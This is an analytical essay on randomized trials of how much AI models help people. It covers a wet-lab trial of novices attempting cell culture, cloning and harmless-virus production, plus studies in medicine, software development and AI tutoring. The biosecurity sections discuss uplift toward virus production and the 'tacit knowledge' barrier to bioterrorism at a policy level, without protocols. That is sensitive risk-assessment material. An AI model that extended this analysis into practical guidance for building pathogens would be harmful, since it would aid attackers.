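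Participants had five tasks, starting with learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a larger design) and virus production (getting cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself). Biologists generally consider this virus simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. In the last task, participants measured an amount of RNA.

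The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find their own method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, but they could make as many attempts as they liked.

The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks as the primary endpoint. Participants did not carry the product of one task into the next, so even the nine who finished had not taken a single project from a genetic sequence to a virus.

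Participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before passing them on, and the statisticians wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. These steps prevent biased marking, but people without a model could still have become discouraged, although the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

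After the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, the researchers cut the virus yield required for success to a fifth of the original one, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original one. In the group with models, 14 people met the new standard, though only 10 had reached the milestone that was supposed to mark partial progress. The change doesn't obviously favour either group, but it shows that the success rates depend partly on the yield the researchers chose to require.

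### Results for each task

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. For the three core tasks together, it was about three in four.

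The cell culture result is the best evidence that models helped, but it is weaker than its P value of 0.059 suggests. The test was one-sided, looking only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a P value of roughly 0.1. The researchers also compared the groups on four individual tasks after the pipetting exercise, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If models had no effect and the four results were independent, at least one P value would be 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time.

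The difference in cell culture was larger among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But attendance came after random assignment, so the people who stayed may differ between the groups in ways that those who enrolled did not.

People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, averaged over the whole trial. Half of them had succeeded by day 31, whereas the internet-only group didn't reach that point until day 45, close to the end. A longer trial might have found higher success rates in both groups and a smaller gap between them. In that case, someone with no deadline would gain less from the model than the eight-week figures suggest, unless slow progress made them give up.

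Only people who had already succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Of those, 14 of 53 succeeded with models (26%) and 9 of 42 without (21%). So about half of the models' apparent advantage in virus production came from helping more people qualify to attempt it.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without. These comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In a statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

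### Why moderate uplift remains possible

If models doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. That increase would matter a great deal for biosecurity, but Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 17%.

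The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its planners had expected. At the actual completion rate, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even this trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its co-authors, for the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

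With so few successes, one or two people can reverse the result. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true completion rate between about 2% and 13%. The trial therefore rules out a completion rate as high as 25% for similar people using similar models for eight weeks.

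Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It estimates an effect for each task, pulls that estimate part of the way towards the average of the others, and allows for differences in participants' ability. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a new task of the same general kind, it gives a 1.4-fold gain (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all.

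The observed ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the estimate of 1.32 depends on data from other tasks, mainly those at which more people succeeded. This is reasonable if models help about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but less so if they gave particularly bad advice about cloning. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are very few for estimating how much the effect varies between tasks. The 1.4-fold figure is probably the best single summary of the trial, but I would be cautious about using it for any task that isn't much like these five.

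### What experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
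|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

If the forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people with access to models would have finished instead of four. Righetti, in a post for METR, says the result points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. But forecasters also had views about how hard the tasks were, so the survey doesn't isolate what they inferred from benchmark scores.

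The virologists' forecasts illustrate this. They were the furthest off on both completion rates, but the ratio between their two medians, 1.3, is the smallest of the forecast ratios in the table and close to the pooled estimate of 1.32. Their main mistake seems to have been about novices, whom they expected to do far better than they did even without a model. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet-only group and overestimated what models would add. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, and with 17 virologists the differences between groups are uncertain.)

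Learning the result changed the forecasters' views only a little. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people finished with models and 5% without. Even with this fivefold uplift, their median estimate was only 0.7%, roughly double the initial 0.3%. The forecasters evidently thought much of the risk depends on things a laboratory trial doesn't measure.

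The forecasters, who had overestimated the models once, now expected very slow improvement. Their median forecast for a real repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, was that 7% of the group with models would finish, rising to 11% by 2030.

### Other laboratory studies

A similar pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory involved ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took about three days and involved getting harmless bacteria to produce a protein (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

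On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but its account of the second attempts adds up to only two.

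Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt, so the success rates don't measure what either group could have done alone. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without the model could mostly manage it. Active Site's task was too hard. A trial is most informative when a moderate share of the comparison group succeeds, and it is hard to predict which task will produce that.

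The Los Alamos researchers argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed observations of how people use the model. In an early version of the study, for instance, participants kept getting instructions from ChatGPT to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations help explain failures, but deciding whether to release a model also requires knowing how often they happen, and five people per group is too few to estimate that.

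Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone, and that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding needn't conflict with Active Site's result, because writing a plan is an early step, and Active Site's participants also got through early steps more often with models. How much uplift the second finding shows depends on how many novices would have succeeded without a model. In Active Site's cell culture task, more than half did.

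### Where the cloning attempts failed

Cloning was the only task at which fewer people succeeded with models than without them. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It concentrates on how participants decided which of 17 supplied pieces would fit together and by what method, which they had to do before touching any DNA. This decision requires no manual skill, and a model with enough information should be able to make it.

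In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, which made the lab work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested other pieces of DNA along with the right ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage, in the group with models | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
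|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used a workable combination and method | 29 | 31 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 31 people who failed at the third stage, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. More people therefore failed because of a bad choice than because of what happened later at the bench. Among those whose choices could have worked, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, rather than the 21% that the original coding implied.

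Suppose a better model had guided all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

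These counts also cover only the people with models. The internet-only group had to make the same choice, and 14 of them completed the task. To work out how much harm the models' bad advice did, researchers would need to know how many people in that group also chose wrongly. The counts do show that models gave no advantage at a point where they could have given a large one.

The conversations help explain why. The models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and poorly written prompts confused them much more easily. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often “rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong”.

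### Benchmark, user or bench

There are at least three possible reasons why high benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished work. The benchmarks may have left out abilities that the tasks required, the participants may have got too little out of the models, or the participants may have lacked the manual skill to use good advice. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the cloning task partly distinguishes them. If a model gives the wrong answer even when an expert writes the prompt, the problem is a weakness in the model that a good score elsewhere had hidden. If the model answers the expert correctly but not the novice, the problem is elicitation. If the novice receives the right answer and still fails, the most likely obstacle is a lack of manual skill.

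The first explanation is clearly right in part. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out general molecular biology, so a high score on it was never good evidence about cloning. The mistake was in how people used the test. But the trial's organisers also looked at scores on cloning questions when they chose the models, and the models still frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

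Elicitation is harder to separate from this, because a model that needs a precise question is both weaker and harder to use. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details to include. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas trained researchers can check a suggestion and work around its errors. This also fits the desk-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices using models often scored below the models alone.

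The participants left some of the models' abilities unused. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have helped them identify a problem. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Righetti points out that the trial's results reflect both what the model can do and what people could get out of it, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

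Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. The evidence is weak because the interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73 for each standard deviation of use, is compatible with a strong link. The researchers also did not assign people to different levels of use, and those who were struggling may have asked the model more questions.

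Lack of manual skill also explains part of the result. Seventeen people made a workable choice in the cloning task but did not finish it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is awkward to describe. But the cloning data contradict the simplest version of this explanation, in which the models supplied the knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill to use it.

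Of the three, wrong or fragile advice seems the most important for cloning, though this may not hold for virus production, where nobody has published a similar count. It also affects how long the trial's result will remain useful, because better models can quickly remove mistakes in advice, while manual skill improves only with practice. If 2026 models get the cloning choice right even with a clumsy prompt, the 2025 trial probably understates what novices could do with them, and the 7% forecast for a 2026 repeat looks low.

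### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many writers on biosecurity regard tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, as the main protection against amateurs with good instructions. The Los Alamos researchers likewise say that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus “is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells”. The article adds that textbooks alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

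Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that many people already acquire them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms.

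The trial supports them on basic skills. Half of the internet-only group met the pipetting standard within about three days, without a teacher. More than half of that group also succeeded at cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than expected and say that it challenges the belief that such skills require a mentor. (Their own planning figure for cell culture was 53%, almost exactly what happened, so the surprise must have been relative to what other people believed.)

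The figures for students are less convincing, because students learn from teachers and from each other, and the degree count leaves out everyone who gave up. Some tacit knowledge belongs to a group rather than to any one person, as Jia and colleagues note. Active Site's participants couldn't ask anyone for help or post a question online. A real attacker could do both, perhaps under a pretext, and could also practise for longer than 156 hours. But the attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials that the trial supplied.

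Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to develop, but they disagree about whether a dangerous project requires it. The trial can't resolve this because it used an easier virus and split the work into separate exercises. Still, many people learned the basic skills in eight weeks, which suggests that it would be unwise to rely on inexperience alone as a safeguard.

### Novices or experts

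Most trials study novices because of the fear that a model could make any one of a very large number of untrained people capable of an attack. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* lists three technical barriers that currently make attacks by lone individuals very unlikely. One is the specialised skills needed to make a virus, and the paper considers how a future AI system might teach them. Novices are also easier to recruit than experts and more alike, which makes for a cleaner experiment.

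Critics reply that trained people will benefit from a model first, since they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If so, a trial with novices would reveal the risk late. Past biological attacks support this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A person who can already do most of the work may need help with only one step, and a model could supply that help long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process.

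However, novices can pose more danger than experts if there are enough of them. Suppose that for every expert who wants to cause harm there are 1,000 such novices. A model that raises the experts' chance of success by 10 percentage points then adds as many expected attacks as one that raises the novices' chance by 0.01 points. No laboratory trial could detect an increase that small. A trial that finds no significant uplift among 153 people therefore does little to rule out danger from large numbers of novices, and if experts matter more, its participants were the wrong group to study. Either way, the trial is more useful as evidence about how models help people than as a direct estimate of the number of attacks.

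The 127 novices who took a nonverbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, about the same as the effect of having a model (1.8 times). An average member of the public would therefore probably have done worse than these participants, with or without a model. It is unclear whether the model would have helped such a person more or less, because the trial estimated that difference very imprecisely.

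Trials with experts would be harder to run. METR's post notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research with possible military or criminal uses needs closer oversight. Experts also differ so much that comparing two groups would require many of them. Comparing each expert's performance with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices, would reduce this problem, but the two sets of tasks would have to be equally hard.

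People with some training, such as biology graduates who have spent a year in a laboratory, may be the most informative group to study next. There are enough of them to recruit, and they already have the basic skills that many of the novices failed for lack of. If models helped this group much more than they helped the novices, the first trial's result would be weak evidence of how much models help the people most likely to succeed.

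## Trials in medicine, software and teaching

Unlike studies of misuse, trials in medicine, software and teaching can recruit the people who will use the product, sometimes more than a thousand of them, and give them tasks close to their ordinary work. These trials show which features of people and settings change a model's effect, though they don't measure how much a model would help an attacker.

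### Medical advice for the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2026. Andrew Bean, the Oxford researcher who led it, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a language model play the patient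 in simulated conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | about 61% | about 57% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | about 47% | no clear difference from people with a model |

Given the whole scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition, but they did so in only about two-thirds of their conversations with people. This was partly because people left out information, as they did at the start of 16 conversations in a sample of 30. People then had to pick the right condition from the several that a model suggested, and their final answers included a relevant one only about half as often as the conversations did.

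The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

At naming a condition, the models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than people using them. At choosing a level of care, the gap was only about 12 points, mainly because the models weren't very good at that task themselves. A single correction factor for predicting people's results from the models' scores would therefore fail even within this one trial.

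Simulated patients did much better than real people at naming conditions, so a test using them would have missed most of the problem. This is a serious drawback because developers use simulated users to avoid the cost of recruiting real ones.

Novices with models easily beat novices without them in the desk-based biology trial, but in the Oxford trial people with models did worse than the control group at naming conditions. The biology novices had a complete written question, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. The Oxford participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic and leave out more. The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current assistants.

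### Medical exams and hospital records

A doctor who gives a model a patient's notes avoids some of these problems, because the notes already contain most of the relevant details. But a high exam score may still not predict good performance on real notes. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) checked this for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam.

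The researchers took the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten cases in which a doctor had written it in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models could reach the same decision from the clinical notes. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that every question had the same number of matched cases and that the overall accuracy covers all of them.

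| Model | MedQA | Real cases, overall | Real cases, after a right MedQA answer | Real cases, after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

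Alaa and colleagues find little difference between the third and fourth columns and conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict a right decision on a similar real case. That comparison understates how well the benchmark predicts real decisions. Overall accuracy already includes the cases that follow right answers, so the two figures have to be close for any model that answers most questions correctly. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the real cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly and only about 9% when it hadn't, so the questions were quite informative for this model, though they were nearly useless for GPT-4.

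MedQA was much less useful for choosing a model. Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA scores and accuracy on real cases is about −0.06. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on real notes, the correlation is 0.18. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital that chose GPT-4 over Llama 3 for its exam score would have picked the model that did worse on these records.

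Real notes contain many more medical concepts than exam questions do, and many of those concepts are irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also offers a list of possible answers, and the models' scores fell as the list got longer. Compared with clinical practice, MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment.

The researchers acknowledge that the matching is crude, because two patients with the same diagnosis can present very differently. The "right" decision is only what one doctor wrote down, and the results come from a single medical centre. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the scores, which would protect patients' privacy and show each hospital whether a benchmark is informative about its patients.

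### Experienced programmers

Early experiments with programmers found large benefits from AI. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with an AI assistant. Almost any programmer could attempt that task, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of a very different group, experts working on software they knew well.

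The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided by a simulated coin flip whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

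Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' estimates.

The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They still misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time a model saves them.

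Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and so probably used it where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects extremely well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

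The researchers didn't randomly vary any of these factors and warn against relying on any one of them. But AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew better, which fits the idea that it helps people less when they already know the answer. The trial is therefore compatible with large time savings for people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

Skilled users gained the most from a model in the invented example given earlier for the reweighting formula, but expertise seems to have had the opposite effect among these developers. Anyone applying a result to more skilled people therefore can't assume they know even whether to adjust it up or down.

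### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

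A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers don't submit the tasks it helps with most. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on four tasks in five and 80% on the fifth. Its overall saving is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. If the developer submits only tasks where AI saves 5%, the trial will find a saving of 5%. Neither a larger sample nor reweighting would correct this, because the trial contains no tasks of the missing kind.

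METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR thinks AI probably saved more time than it estimated, which seems right because so many of the most promising tasks were missing. Some of this selection also occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on those developers' work as a whole.

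The ten returning developers provide the best evidence of change over time, because comparing their results with the first trial's keeps the kind of developer roughly constant. But six of the original 16 did not return, and nobody knows how the tasks changed.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and AI access assigned by person rather than by task. Assigning access by person would stop participants from choosing tasks according to whether AI might be allowed, but even more people might refuse to take part if they risked spending the whole study without AI.

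### Code that passes the tests

A coding benchmark usually accepts any solution that passes its automatic tests, but the people who maintain a software project apply stricter standards. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them who or what had written the code. The five models that produced the solutions ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

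The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected solutions were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

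The 68% baseline comes from only 47 solutions, so the interval around it runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The study also assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. METR checked failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem. But if the tests reject valid solutions more often than that, as OpenAI's criticism of them suggests, the real gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

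A score of 60% on the benchmark didn't mean that a project could use 60% of the model's solutions as they were. Differences between people or tasks can't explain the gap, because the same solutions were judged by both standards. However, the models had just one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a review, so the result doesn't show that these models were unable to write acceptable code.

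One response is to change the test, as Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* does in a set of 150 tasks developed with more than 20 maintainers. A solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer reject it. This should predict acceptance better, but it still doesn't measure how much time a person saves. Cognition also sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the results.

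### Software with current models

The early 2025 finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. In a progress report, METR (2026) says newer models materially speed developers up, but no randomised trial has reliably measured the speedup.

Most of the available figures are self-reported. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. By October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

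According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those reports as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

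The two figures can both be roughly right. Suppose AI made researchers 12 times as fast at half of the work needed for a new model (an invented share) and left the other half unchanged. The whole project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% as long, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Someone who wants to know how quickly AI will advance needs the figure for the whole project, even if every employee's estimate is accurate.

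Teams can also lose some of what individuals gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, and their results range from a large gain to a substantial loss.

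Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons over eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end, while pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. An outside organisation wrote and ran the mathematics tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils in the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

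In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils practised on the learning website Khan Academy during existing remedial sessions and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. They report a gain of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, randomly gave some of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses. Students could ask it about materials the instructor had selected. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it.

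| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | pupils in grades 7 and 8 | low-performing middle school pupils | undergraduates |
| Tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | an assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Role in class | teachers built lessons around it | available during practice | available on the course website |
| Use | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | 96% tried it, but few used it often | about 15% ever used it |
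| Outcome | independent mathematics test | mathematics achievement | final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The trials differ in the tool, the teacher's role, the subject, the outcome and the comparison group as well as the population, so they can't show that AI tutors help pupils in poor countries and harm American students. The units also differ, since a standard deviation of course grades in Maryland isn't the same amount of learning as a standard deviation on a mathematics test in Sierra Leone. To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would have to run the same programme in both places and measure it with the same test.

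### How much students used the tutors

The most obvious difference between the trials is how participants used the AI. Oreopoulos and Low report that in Tennessee the median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students but that "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes another AI tutor that pupils used for an average of two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme called for an hour.

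In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder instead emphasises the Tennessee trial's estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure could be right for a school that can get its pupils to participate, but a school that only gives them the programme should expect a gain closer to 0.06 or 0.08.

Figures for full participation also depend on assumptions. Google estimates that 12 hours of Guided Learning raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. Dividing the average effect by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours gives a similar figure (0.258/0.69 = 0.37), but this assumes that pupils who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing. In the same study, Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, which implies a gain of only 0.19 from 12 hours. The true effect may well lie between the two, so a forecast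 for a school with different habits could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Google had expected much lower use because voluntary take-up of new educational technology is often around 5%. If only 5% of pupils had completed the 12 hours and the others had gained nothing, then even using the higher estimate, the average gain would have been 0.02 standard deviations.

Only 14.63% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, which makes the Maryland result hard to interpret. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 among 1,353 students in the same courses, and 2.88 points lower in the whole sample, where the difference was not statistically significant. If the whole 4.12-point loss came from users, and the same share of students used the assistant in those courses, users would have lost an average of about 28 points each (4.12/0.1463). That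 is hard to believe, especially as about 40% of users had only one session.

So most of the difference must have had other causes. With 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could have shifted the average. Instructors may have taught differently because they knew the assistant was available. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) says that students with access may have gone to office hours less, which could in principle affect even those who never opened the assistant. Students who used it mostly asked for answers, but this can explain only a small part of the loss.

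### Skill and supervision

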